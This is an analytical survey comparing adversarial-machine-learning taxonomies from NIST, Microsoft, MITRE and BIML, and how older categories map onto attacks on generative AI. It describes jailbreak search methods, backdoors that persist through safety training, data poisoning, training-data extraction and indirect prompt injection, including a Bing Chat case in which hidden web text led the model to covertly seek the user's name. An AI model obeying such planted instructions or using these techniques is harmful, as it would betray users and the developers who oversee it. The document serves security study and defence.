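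In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), McGraw explained that 23 of the 81 risks are inside this box. The 2020 report had offered controls to engineers, but for these 23 risks the new report made suggestions to regulators, because a customer cannot clean a data set that the company will not disclose. McGraw compared the information he wanted from companies to the list of ingredients on a can of food.

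According to Duo, the top risk on the new list was "recursive pollution", in which a language model's incorrect text ends up in the training data of later models. This is the looping risk from 2020, which was not in the first top ten. The original example was one company's translation service, but by 2024 many people were publishing text from language models, and developers were collecting training data from across the internet. Poisoned data and encoding integrity remained concerns for the group, and prompt manipulation was a new one.

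The group's view of testing had not changed either. McGraw dismissed attempts to prove a language model safe by having people attack it. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he said, referring to penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. A failed attack shows only that the model resisted that attack. Testing can still reveal weaknesses that a design review missed, as the test with gelatin fingers did.

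## Threat frameworks for practitioners, 2018–2020

BIML's list of risks was one of several attempts around 2020 to make research on attacks usable by engineers and security staff. The US standards agency NIST organised the academic categories for risk assessment. Researchers at Microsoft and Harvard listed attacks alongside failures that happen without an attacker. Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, grouped attacks by the steps of an intrusion.

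### NIST's draft report 8269

Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out to standardise the field's vocabulary. They reviewed more than a dozen surveys and relied mainly on five, including "Wild Patterns" and one by Papernot and colleagues. They also used the Berkeley group's papers from 2006, 2010 and 2011. NIST's guidance on risk assessment covers threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, so the draft has a dimension for each:

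| Dimension | Main divisions |
|---|---|
| Attacks | The target, from physical sensors to the model's output; the technique; the attacker's knowledge |
| Defences | Those against attacks during training, such as removing suspicious data, and those against attacks on the finished model, such as adversarial training |
| Consequences | Violations of integrity, availability and confidentiality, with privacy as a kind of confidentiality |

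The techniques follow the Berkeley division into causative and exploratory attacks. Training attacks include poisoning, while attacks on a finished model are either evasion or "oracle" attacks, which query the model for information. The four kinds of integrity violation, from reduced confidence to source-target misclassification, match the goals in Papernot and colleagues' 2015 grid.

Tabassi and colleagues separated the consequences of an attack from the attack itself, which was new. Earlier surveys had treated harm as part of the attacker's intent, but Tabassi and colleagues pointed out that it also depends on the defence and may not be what the attacker wanted. For example, the dictionary attack on SpamBayes caused a different kind of harm once the defender had adjusted the filter's thresholds.

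The draft also distinguishes model theft, which violates confidentiality, from a leak of personal information, which also violates privacy. Papernot and colleagues' survey had put both under "Privacy". But the draft is inconsistent about whose privacy counts. Its main text includes people whose records were not in the training data, as in the warfarin attack, while its glossary leaves them out.

Neither the outline nor the 104-term glossary has an entry for backdoors, although three groups had demonstrated them in 2017. One passage describes membership inference as testing whether a record comes from the same distribution as the training data. In Yeom and colleagues' game, members and non-members come from the same distribution, so the answer would be yes for both.

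In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, Galyardt, VanHoudnos and a colleague noted that the draft summarised academic work, mostly on supervised learning and classification, in academic terms. They urged NIST to take a broader view because the taxonomy would influence policy. NIST withdrew the draft in 2023 in favour of a new one.

### Failures with and without an attacker

Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, wrote for software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers. They revised their first version, from 2018, after consulting teams at Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments. They noticed that developers and lawyers tended to think of machine-learning failures as familiar attacks such as data theft. To show the difference, they recorded whether each attack breaks the usual technical rules on access:

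| Intentional failure | What the attacker does | Breaks access rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | Alters a query to get a desired response | No |
| Poisoning attack | Contaminates training | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers secret features through queries | No |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | No |
| Model stealing | Copies the model through queries | No |
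| Reprogramming | Makes the system do a different task | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Makes an object that fools the model | No |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | Queries a customer's model to recover the customer's data | Yes |
| Attacking the supply chain | Tampers with a model that others download | Yes |
| Backdoor | Supplies a model with a hidden trigger | Yes |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary software bug | Yes |

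In the first seven attacks, the attacker can use the system much as a legitimate user would, so a company that looks only for break-ins may miss them. The distinction also matters legally, because computer-crime laws often depend on whether access was unauthorised. Kumar and colleagues did not think that labelling an attack as unauthorised access settled the legal question. For example, whether a malicious provider has exceeded its authority may depend on its contract with the customer.

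The categories overlap. A physical adversarial example is a perturbation attack carried out with an object, and Gu and colleagues' work appears under both backdoors and the supply chain.

The other list contains six unintentional failures. The first two concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward.

| Unintentional failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
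| Reward hacking | The system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal |
| Distributional shift | The system cannot adapt when conditions differ from those it was tested in |
| Natural adversarial examples | The system gets an unaltered but difficult input wrong |
| Common corruption | The system cannot handle tilted, zoomed or noisy images |
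| Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions |

Kumar and colleagues illustrated distributional shift with an experiment in which two systems learned to avoid lava in a simulation, then failed when the researchers moved the lava slightly. Their example of a side effect was a robot that knocks over a vase because it is rewarded only for moving a box.

Tabassi and colleagues had excluded such failures from their draft because no adversary causes them. Kumar and colleagues listed them alongside poisoning because people responsible for a system need to understand how it can fail, whatever the cause. They also wanted to help policymakers distinguish the causes. For instance, either drift or poisoning may cause a spam filter to start missing spam. Retraining on recent mail is a sensible response to drift but may make poisoning worse.

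However, an investigator cannot tell from the two lists which cause produced a given failure. Their definition of an unintentional failure, a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", fits a robot that maximises the wrong reward but not a classifier that misidentifies a car in fog.

Microsoft used the taxonomy to change its procedures, giving engineers a threat model to apply before releasing a machine-learning system and incident responders a scale for rating flaws. Policy writing also drew on the taxonomy. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) refers readers to it for categories of attack. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggests treating its intentional failures as candidates for the Common Weakness Enumeration, an existing catalogue of kinds of software flaw.

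### What 28 organisations knew

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine-learning systems. At each one, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and was mainly worried about targeted phishing and malware.

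Many security analysts assumed that popular software such as TensorFlow was already secure against these attacks. Some organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to deal with the problem.

The interviewers then went through the 11 intentional failures and asked which would affect the organisation most. Poisoning received ten answers, model stealing six, model inversion four, backdoors four and membership inference three. Adversarial examples, which had made the field famous, received only two. The researchers suggested that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, the Microsoft chatbot discussed below.

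Some of the figures are inconsistent. The ranking adds up to 29 answers, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack. The introduction reports that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, while the detailed findings give 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer satisfactorily.

The sample also included no start-ups, and most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe. Most worked in security-sensitive fields, and all had fairly mature machine-learning programmes. They may therefore have known more than the average organisation, in which case awareness would generally be lower than in this sample. The ranking is weaker evidence about the organisations' vocabulary, since the interviewers had just explained the list. Still, a later study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues also found low awareness, according to *Comparative Insights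 on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026).

The interview study recommended a searchable repository of attacks, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods used to break into ordinary computer networks. Analysts already used ATT&CK to look up techniques, the groups known to use them and ways to detect them.

### Attacks as steps in an intrusion

In 2020, Microsoft and MITRE published a matrix of attacks on machine learning systems, modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK framework, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM and NVIDIA. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) presented the matrix as a tool for security analysts. Microsoft and MITRE chose the ATT&CK format because analysts already knew it. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites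 a survey in which more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK.

In ATT&CK, a tactic is an intruder's goal, and a technique is a way of achieving it. *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) lists techniques in columns under seven tactics: reconnaissance, initial access, execution, persistence, defence evasion, exfiltration and impact. Techniques specific to machine learning, such as membership inference, are in orange, and those from ATT&CK, such as phishing, are in white. The matrix includes both kinds because its developers found that real attackers used ordinary intrusion techniques, machine-learning techniques or both.

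*Case Studies Page* describes an exercise in which Microsoft's own security testers set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, its cloud platform. These are the steps, with the closest column for each:

| What the testers did | Column | Kind of technique |
|---|---|---|
| Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance | Specific to machine learning |
| Used a valid account and found the model file and training data | Initial access | Ordinary |
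| Searched offline for adversarial examples | Defence evasion | Specific to machine learning |
| Reached the running service through an exposed interface | Execution | Ordinary |
| Sent it the adversarial examples | Defence evasion | Specific to machine learning |
| Disrupted the service | Impact | Result of the earlier steps |

Nothing in the account corresponds to persistence, which means keeping access over time. Taking the model file could also count as exfiltration.

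This would be a white-box evasion attack in a taxonomy based on properties. Such a taxonomy would not record how the attackers gained their knowledge of the model, whereas the matrix shows that they used an account with access to the model file. Restricting that account would have made the attack harder, but perhaps not impossible. In another exercise, testers evaded a Microsoft product after practising on a publicly available version of its model.

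One of the case studies involves no machine-learning technique. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, had misconfigured its code repository so that anybody could register an account. A researcher found passwords, keys and access to 70,000 video samples there. An attacker could have stolen or altered training data without knowing anything about machine learning.

Model stealing appears under both reconnaissance and exfiltration, which makes sense because an attacker may want a copy to practise evasion on or to sell. Poisoning appears under defence evasion, which is less natural because an attacker may poison a model simply to make it useless.

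The developers called the matrix a first attempt. It offered no definitive defences and did not rank the risks. Six days before the launch, the descriptions of several techniques still consisted only of the word "stub".

### Tay in three frameworks

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft took it down within 24 hours because it was posting offensive messages. According to the *Case Studies Page*, Tay used its conversations as training data, and a group of ordinary users coordinated to exploit this.

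The NIST draft does not discuss Tay, but its categories apply reasonably well. The table compares all three frameworks:

| Framework | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| NIST draft | Black-box poisoning by adding data; violations of integrity and availability | Who the attackers were and how they cooperated |
| Failure modes | Black-box poisoning that violated integrity without breaking access rules | The order of events and the loss of the service |
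| Threat Matrix | Users coordinated, exploited the feedback loop and poisoned the training data | A separate record of the attackers' knowledge and whether they broke access rules |

The NIST draft's four kinds of integrity violation all concern classification, so they do not cover the attack on Tay, which led it to produce offensive sentences. The attack does fit the broader definition in the draft's glossary, where an integrity violation means causing an output or behaviour that the attacker chose.

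None of the three treats Microsoft's decision to let Tay learn from strangers as a failure in its own right. The matrix mentions the feedback loop, but only as something the users exploited. Kumar and colleagues could also have listed Tay under incomplete testing, in their separate list of failures without an attacker, but they listed it only under poisoning. Separating the two lists encourages readers to look for a single cause, although Tay failed because of both the users' campaign and the design.

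Classifying the incident as poisoning also depends on Microsoft's account of how Tay worked. Neither the failure-mode list nor the case study gives the number of offensive messages that resulted from retraining. If users got Tay to repeat their words without retraining, poisoning did not cause those messages.

### Tactics or properties?

The main argument for organising attacks by tactic is that attackers combine techniques. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks*, Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE praised academic work on specific vulnerabilities, but said it was important to consider how those vulnerabilities "play off one another". An analyst who sees the Azure attack as a sequence can try to stop it at any step, including the ordinary login.

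A list of known techniques is less useful for predicting new attacks than a grid of possible ones. The Berkeley group used its grid to find classes of attack that researchers had neglected, which led to the dictionary attack on spam filters. The matrix was meant to contain only techniques known to work, so it has no empty cells to investigate.

Several of the matrix's cases match attacks that earlier researchers had described. Someone uploaded altered ransomware files to a public malware-sharing site, and security vendors began to classify them as ransomware even though many would not run. Biggio and colleagues had warned in 2012 that attackers could plant training data in such repositories. Researchers got malware past a detector made by Cylance by adding material from harmless files, much as spammers had added good words to their messages. Attackers also fed a face-recognition system prepared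 video in place of the camera's output, which corresponds to the second of Ratha and colleagues' eight attack points.

The cases are little evidence of how often real attackers use these methods. By December 2020 there were 11, and only Tay, the ransomware files and the false camera feed clearly fell outside research and authorised testing. One of the others, the replication of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, used public documentation and involved no break-in.

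To test whether a classifier can withstand evasion, a developer needs to specify what the attacker knows and can change, and the matrix does not set those limits. The matrix was probably the better choice for an analyst watching a company's network, who needs to recognise a sequence of events that the Berkeley axes do not describe. However, its case studies did not test whether people who used it detected more attacks.

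## Which older categories carried into generative-AI frameworks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) replaced NIST's withdrawn 2019 draft. It treats predictive systems, which classify or score things, separately from generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. Most of the older categories appear in the predictive half under familiar names. Fewer appear in the generative half, and some of those have a different meaning there.

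### Two editions

The first edition is labelled 2023 but came out in January 2024, and the second followed in March 2025. Both classify an attack by the type of system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the predictive half, the attacker's goals are to violate availability, integrity or privacy, and the main sections cover evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. The generative half adds a fourth goal and groups attacks mainly by how the attacker reaches the model. It covers attacks through the supply chain, through prompts the attacker types, and through instructions hidden in material the model processes.

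| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth goal for generative AI | Abuse | Misuse |
| Older attacks named as applying to generative AI | Data poisoning, model poisoning, model extraction, evasion | The same without evasion |
| Supply-chain attacks | Unsafe file formats; poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning |
| What a generative-AI attacker may control or use | Training data, queries, outside documents, source code | Training data, queries, outside documents, the model itself |
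| Index of attacks | None | Numbered entries |

Vassilev said in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* that "misuse" replaced "abuse" because it covers a wider range of exploits and matches other standards.

The first edition has a subsection on unsafe file formats, which can run an attacker's code when somebody loads a downloaded model. This is an ordinary software flaw, like the "software dependencies" in Kumar and colleagues' list. The second edition drops that subsection and leaves attacks that resemble traditional hacking to other taxonomies. Both editions exclude faults that no attacker causes, which made up much of BIML's list.

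NIST's publication page shows no later edition. It links to a corrected file from April 2025 and has a June 2025 note about an error on the page where the index begins. The index also does not always match the rest of the report. The diagram of generative attacks includes model extraction, but the index lists it only under predictive AI. The index puts "Training Data Attacks" under privacy, but the passage it refers to is about poisoning.

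### The older categories compared

The table shows what became of each older category in the generative half of the 2025 edition.

| Older category | Place in the generative half | Attacker's access | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No entry; its methods appear under direct prompting attacks | Queries, sometimes with an open model to practise on | An answer the developer tried to prevent, not a wrong label |
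| Availability poisoning | Data poisoning | Training data, often through public websites | Unusable output, not lower test accuracy |
| Targeted poisoning | Same name | Training data, or a model that others download | A bad answer to chosen queries |
| Backdoor | Backdoor poisoning | The same | Any behaviour the attacker chose, including an end to refusals |
| Membership inference | In the index, but with no discussion of its own | Queries | Often a step towards extracting text |
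| Model inversion | Closest match is training data extraction | Queries, ideally with part of the text already known | Actual training text, not a likeness |
| Model extraction | Same name | Queries | Some of the model's dimensions and parameters |
| Availability violation | Availability breakdown | Queries, training data or documents that the model reads | A slow, empty or restricted service, not false positives |

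### Evasion under another name

A chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed set of labels, so an attacker can't succeed simply by making it choose the wrong one. This may be why the second edition stopped listing evasion among the attacks on generative AI. Its glossary definition of an adversarial example is still broad enough to cover evasion there, since it describes an altered input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior".

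The older methods are still in use, for example in direct prompting attacks, where the attacker is the system's user. The attacker can find an effective prompt by choosing a measure of success, such as how likely the answer is to begin with "Sure", and searching for text that raises it. The search can follow gradients, as in attacks on image classifiers, or try random changes. Some of the resulting phrases work with almost any request. Some also transfer to other models, so an attacker can develop them on a model with published weights and use them on one that accepts only queries. Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors through a substitute model in much the same way in 2013.

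The main difference is in the limits on the attacker. Most work on images allowed the attacker only a small change to a given picture, whereas a chatbot's user can type anything. Some attackers keep their text natural to get past filters that detect strange strings of characters. Gilmer and colleagues' scale, which classified attackers by the inputs they can use, describes chatbot attackers better than a norm, which measures the size of a change.

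Vassilev and colleagues do not strictly separate the two halves. Their section on evasion describes an attack that writes a forbidden word in ASCII art. The chatbot then gives harmful information that it refuses to give when the word appears in plain English. This is a jailbreak, but they present it as an adversarial example for text.

The 2025 edition includes evidence of attackers evading predictive systems outside the laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues studied 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. However, the sample excluded pages that the detector had confidently passed as safe, where more sophisticated attacks would be.

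The other main example, attempts to fool the face checks of the identity service ID.me, is less clearly evasion. ID.me recorded more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020, some with pictures or videos of other people. As with the gelatin fingers, a face recogniser that matches a victim's photograph to the victim has classified the photograph correctly.

The edition's history of evasion also has an error. It begins in 1988 with Kearns and Li, whose theorem is about corrupted training data.

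### Poisoning by count or by share

Data poisoning needed the least redefinition. Developers of language models collect much of their training text from public websites, and some published data sets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and replace the content that developers will download from it. The first edition cites research in which poisoning 0.001% of such a data set, or 10,000 items in a set of one billion, caused failures the attacker had chosen.

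The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed about 1% of the training messages, but the figures are not directly comparable because that attack damaged the filter's handling of legitimate mail in general. An attacker who wants only a few particular failures can leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged.

The attacker's share of the training data may also be the wrong measure. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes. Larger models usually train on more text, and 250 documents are 0.025% of a training set of one million but only 0.00025% of a set of 100 million. If the number needed stays roughly constant, adding clean data reduces the attacker's share but does not protect the model. This does not contradict Kearns and Li, whose bound concerns a learner's overall error rate, because a backdoor can leave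 that rate almost unchanged.

As one defence, the publisher of a data set can include a hash of each page's content so that developers can detect later changes. The first edition expressed doubt that this would scale to some of the largest collections. A hash also can't help if the page was already poisoned when the publisher recorded the hash.

The predictive half separates clean-label poisoning from other poisoning, but the generative index does not. Clean-label attacks, such as the one by Shafahi and colleagues, assume that the attacker cannot choose the labels. A language model's first stage of training has no human labels, because the model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Anyone who plants a document therefore controls both the input and the correct answer. Human judgement enters later, when developers train the model on example answers or on people's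 comparisons of answers. Attackers may be able to poison these stages too, since developers sometimes gather the data from many contributors.

### Backdoors and targeted poisoning converge

In the half on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This gives backdoors a separate category, which they lacked in the Berkeley taxonomy. But Vassilev and colleagues apply the rule inconsistently, since they class Liu and colleagues' altered face recogniser as "model poisoning" even though it also responds to a trigger.

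In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and its effect can be much broader than a wrong label. One attack the report cites turns a phrase into a universal jailbreak, so that the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse. Other researchers planted backdoors that remained after further training, including safety training. In Gu and colleagues' earlier test with Swedish traffic signs, the backdoor survived retraining only weakly.

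Backdoors and targeted poisoning are harder to distinguish with text. The 2025 edition's example of targeted poisoning is a model that gives bad summaries whenever a query contains a certain trigger phrase, but the definitions in the predictive half would make this a backdoor because it has a trigger. The practical difference is who is likely to type the phrase. If the trigger is a company's name, ordinary users will set it off by asking about the company, without the attacker being present. Somebody has to insert a meaningless string deliberately. A developer can search user queries for strange strings, but cannot treat every mention of a company as suspicious.

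### From a likeness to the text itself

Fredrikson and colleagues' 2015 attack on a face recogniser produced a typical image of a person. The 2025 edition classifies it as "data reconstruction", although it notes that the attack does not directly reconstruct training data. The corresponding category in generative AI is training data extraction, in which an attacker prompts a model until it produces text it was trained on. Papernot and colleagues had used nearly the same name for attacks that recovered no complete record.

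Vassilev and colleagues credit Carlini and colleagues with the first practical demonstration of training-data extraction from generative language models. Carlini's team planted "canaries", artificial strings unlike the rest of the training data, and measured how well the model had memorised them. Canaries make the result easy to check because the model is unlikely to produce them by chance. In 2021, Carlini and other researchers extracted real training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. They prompted it with many opening words, then used membership inference to judge which outputs came from the training data.

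Later work produced some more specific findings:

- Some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, but could attribute them to the wrong person.
- Attackers extracted parts of *New York Times* articles by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue from its own output.
- Larger models were more likely to reproduce text exactly.
- Access to a service for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, made extraction easier.

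The harm from extraction depends on what is extracted. The newspaper articles had already been published, so the likely harm is to the copyright owner. An email address taken from an obscure page can harm the person it belongs to, although a stranger learns less from it if they can't tell whether the model has matched it to the right person. Extraction generally works better when the attacker already knows more of the text, so a success rate measured with long, accurate prompts will overstate the risk from someone who knows none of it.

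### The uncertain place of membership inference

Membership inference became more precise for classifiers, but its place in generative AI became less clear. Shokri and colleagues measured success mostly on equal numbers of members and non-members. Researchers now also measure how reliable an attack is when it wrongly identifies very few non-members as members. According to Vassilev and colleagues, shadow models do about as well by that measure as the test by Yeom and colleagues, which takes much less computation and uses only how well the model fits a record.

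Carlini and colleagues' LiRA attack accounts for the fact that some records are easy for any model. It trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, then fits a bell curve to each group's scores. Suppose the average score is 4 for models trained with the record and 1 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 3.5 is then e³, or about 20, times as likely for a model trained with the record as for one trained without it. An attacker who started with a 50% estimate of membership would raise it to about 95%. For an easy record, both groups might average 4. A score of 3.5 would then give no evidence of membership either way, but an attack using a simple threshold might still count the record as a member.

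This method is difficult to apply to a large language model because every shadow model requires another training run. The simpler test has a different problem. Yeom and colleagues linked an attacker's advantage to the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. A model that is trained on an enormous amount of text, and on most of it only a few times, may have a very small gap for a typical document. It may still memorise some unusual or repeated passages, so an attacker could extract particular texts even when membership inference is weak on average.

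Membership in a training set is also less clear for generative models. A medical record is either in the set or not, but a paragraph from a news story may be there as a quotation on another site even if the original article is absent. Whether that paragraph counts as a member depends on whether the question is about the words or about the developer's use of a particular document.

The 2025 edition reflects some of this uncertainty. The first edition's diagram of generative attacks included membership inference. The second omits it from the diagram but lists it in the index, and the generative half discusses only its use in extraction.

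As before, differential privacy limits membership inference and reconstruction but does not prevent model extraction. The strength of its guarantee depends on ε. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release, according to the edition. At that value, the upper bound on an attacker's advantage is less than one part in 100 million below 1, so differential privacy guarantees almost no protection against membership inference. The actual leakage may be far smaller than this bound allows. Auditors estimate it by planting canaries or attacking the model, but these methods give only a lower bound on leakage.

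### Copying one layer of a production model

Tramèr and colleagues had recovered every parameter of a logistic regression. The main result for commercial large language models in the 2025 edition is much more limited. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the width of some models' internal layers and the weights of only the last layer.

A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word it might produce next. There are far more words than internal numbers, so the scores cannot vary independently. Take an invented model with two internal numbers, a and b, and three possible words, which it scores as a, b and a + b. An attacker might see these outputs:

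| Query | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The third score is always the sum of the other two, so two internal numbers are enough to compute all three columns. With more queries and a larger vocabulary, the same linear algebra gives the width of a real layer. It can recover the layer's weights only up to symmetries, which are changes that leave the scores the same, such as doubling the internal numbers and halving the weights.

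The report says that exact extraction of machine-learning models is impossible, which is puzzling because it has just mentioned Tramèr and colleagues, whose equations give the exact weights of a logistic regression. Symmetries also partly explain the claim, which makes sense for neural networks because different sets of weights can produce the same outputs.

The glossary defines model extraction as obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters. This leaves out a form of distillation in which a customer trains a new model on the answers of another company's model. The customer may copy much of the original's behaviour without learning any of its weights. The half on predictive AI allows for this, since it discusses copies that perform similarly to the original. A company worried about competitors needs the broader definition, because rounding or hiding the scores would hinder the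 attack on the last layer but would not stop anyone from collecting answers.

### Availability attacks on a finished model

The Berkeley group's two classes for exploratory availability attacks had almost no examples in 2010, but now have clearer ones. Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make a neural network do far more computation than usual, and they need only query access. Barreno and colleagues had imagined a similar attack, in which a spammer sends many images to a filter that is slow to analyse them.

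Language models follow instructions, which gives attackers other ways to disrupt service. An attacker can use a short passage in a web page to instruct a model to perform a long task before it answers, not to use its search tool, or to produce text that causes the system to return an empty reply. None of these attacks needs a false positive. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as disrupting other users' timely and reliable access, which covers all of them. So far, the only evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations, which show that the attacks are possible but not that they are common.

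### What replaced the Berkeley axes

NIST's 2019 draft used the terms "causative" and "exploratory", but the glossary of the 2025 edition contains neither. The 2025 edition instead separates attacks during training from attacks after deployment. This groups most of the older attacks in the same way, and it avoids applying "exploratory" to attacks that involve no exploration.

The new division works less well for a language model that looks up documents before it answers. An attacker can plant a false document in the collection the model searches, which researchers call knowledge-base poisoning. It resembles training-data poisoning because one planted item can affect many later answers, but the model's parameters do not change, and deleting the document ends the attack. The 2025 edition places it among attacks after deployment, under indirect prompt injection. The Berkeley taxonomy would also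 class it as exploratory, even though it is called poisoning.

The specificity axis has no direct replacement, but parts of it have moved into other categories. "Universal" now describes a change to a prompt or image that works on many inputs. "Targeted" keeps both of its older meanings in the same report. In evasion, it means that the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, and in poisoning, it means that the attack is aimed at a few chosen inputs.

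For poisoning, the predictive half largely merges an attack's specificity with the kind of security violation it causes. Availability poisoning degrades a model indiscriminately, while targeted and backdoor poisoning violate integrity on a small set of inputs. This leaves no obvious place for one of the report's own examples, in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious mail would get through. They wanted to get malicious mail through in general, without making the filter useless to everyone. The Berkeley grid had a class for such attacks, the causative, indiscriminate attack on integrity.

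The same problem arises with Perdisci and colleagues' decoys, which made a signature generator miss worms but which Vassilev and colleagues class as an availability attack. They also describe the dictionary attack on SpamBayes as requiring full knowledge of the model and its training data, although its main advantage was that it could use a long word list instead of such knowledge.

The predictive half keeps problem-space constraints, citing Pierazzi and colleagues on how hard it is to turn altered features into working software. The generative half has no such category. Someone who types a prompt writes the actual input directly, so there are no altered features to convert. Some of the constraints return when the attacker hides instructions in a document. The text must still work after software splits the document into pieces and filters them, which Pierazzi and colleagues called robustness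 to preprocessing. It may also have to look harmless to a human reader, which they called plausibility. Pasting the hidden instructions straight into a chatbot doesn't test either condition.

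## Which generative-AI categories were new

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on generative AI also has entries with no obvious counterpart in the older schemes, such as indirect prompt injection and misuse. But a new name can describe an old attack. For example, the same disguised email can be an "exploratory integrity attack" in the Berkeley group's terms and "evasion" in later papers.

### A test of novelty

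Every attack has an attacker, a route into the system and a harm. A strict but workable test is to call a category new only if no single class from before 2021 describes all three.

How many generative-AI categories were new depends on how broadly one reads the older classes. In the Berkeley taxonomy, almost anything that makes a finished model misbehave is an exploratory integrity attack, so very little since 2006 is new if that class is read broadly. A narrow reading would make every attack new, because no two are identical. A more useful standard is whether a defender who knew only the older class would have known whom to distrust, what to protect and what damage to look for.

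The 2017 backdoor attacks pass this test, because a defender relying on the Berkeley group's causative class had no reason to distrust a firm hired to do the training, or to look for errors that appear only when the input contains a trigger.

### Indirect prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model ignore its developer's instructions. Early work assumed the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied chatbots that read web pages or emails for a user. An attacker who controls one of those pages can write instructions in it. The model receives them in the same text as the user's request and may carry them out.

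The researchers tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on mock applications of their own. In one session, hidden text instructed the model to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. The researchers, posing as a journalist, asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, asked about their plans and work, and eventually urged them to follow a link that would have passed the name to the attacker. The model came up with this approach itself, since the hidden text had specified only the goal. Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a jailbreak, but accepted similar text from a web page.

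These were individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds. A similar attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, became much less effective inside larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection as completely uninvestigated, and stressed that a third party could now harm other people's chatbots. Third parties could already attack other people's machine learning systems. Spammers wrote emails to get past other people's filters, and a sticker on a stop sign could endanger the passengers of a self-driving car that misread it.

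The new element is the range of harm the planted material can cause. An email can change its own spam score and, if the filter retrains, the scores of later emails, but it can't make the filter forward the user's other mail to the spammer. An assistant that can read and send mail might do that, so the possible harm extends to everything the assistant has permission to do.

Indirect prompt injection was new among attacks on learning systems, though two entries in the 2019 list by Kumar and colleagues come close to it. One is the physical adversarial example, an object that only causes a wrong answer. The other is reprogramming, which researchers had used to make an image classifier count squares. There, the attacker sends the input and collects the answer, and no other user is involved. A defender who knew both entries would still have had little reason to treat the sentences on a web page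 as possible commands.

### The view from ordinary computer security

Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection, an attack security engineers already knew. In an SQL injection, a website builds a database command from whatever a visitor types into a form, and the visitor types text that the database treats as part of the command. Vassilev and colleagues trace prompt injection to a similar flaw in language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel.

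A closer precedent is an attack in which someone posts code on a forum and other visitors' browsers run it with access to those visitors' accounts. The attacker is a third party, the data act as instructions, and the victim has only opened a page.

The harm also has an older name, the confused deputy, which is a program that a user tricks into misusing authority the user lacks. In the standard example, a user who isn't allowed to write to a company's billing file tells a compiler to save its output there. The compiler has permission, so it overwrites the file. A chatbot that forwards private mail because of instructions on a web page is also a confused deputy.

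If attacks on ordinary software count, indirect prompt injection was not new. But the best-known defense against SQL injection, a similar earlier attack, does not work against it. Database commands have a fixed grammar, so a programmer can send the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database will never run the text. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and users sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions it finds in data, such as when they ask it to work through the to-do list in a document.

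Developers can mark or filter untrusted text, or train models to give some sources of instructions more weight than others, but Vassilev and colleagues report that none of these measures gives full protection. Restricting the model's authority, the remedy for a confused deputy, works better. An assistant that can read mail but can't send anything can't forward it, whatever instructions a web page contains. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems to allow for successful injections, for example by using several models with different permissions.

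### Jailbreaks and evasion

Safety training teaches a chatbot to answer some requests and refuse others, so in effect the chatbot sorts requests into two classes, like a spam filter. In a jailbreak, as in any evasion attack, the sender alters the input to change its classification, so that the chatbot answers a request it would otherwise refuse.

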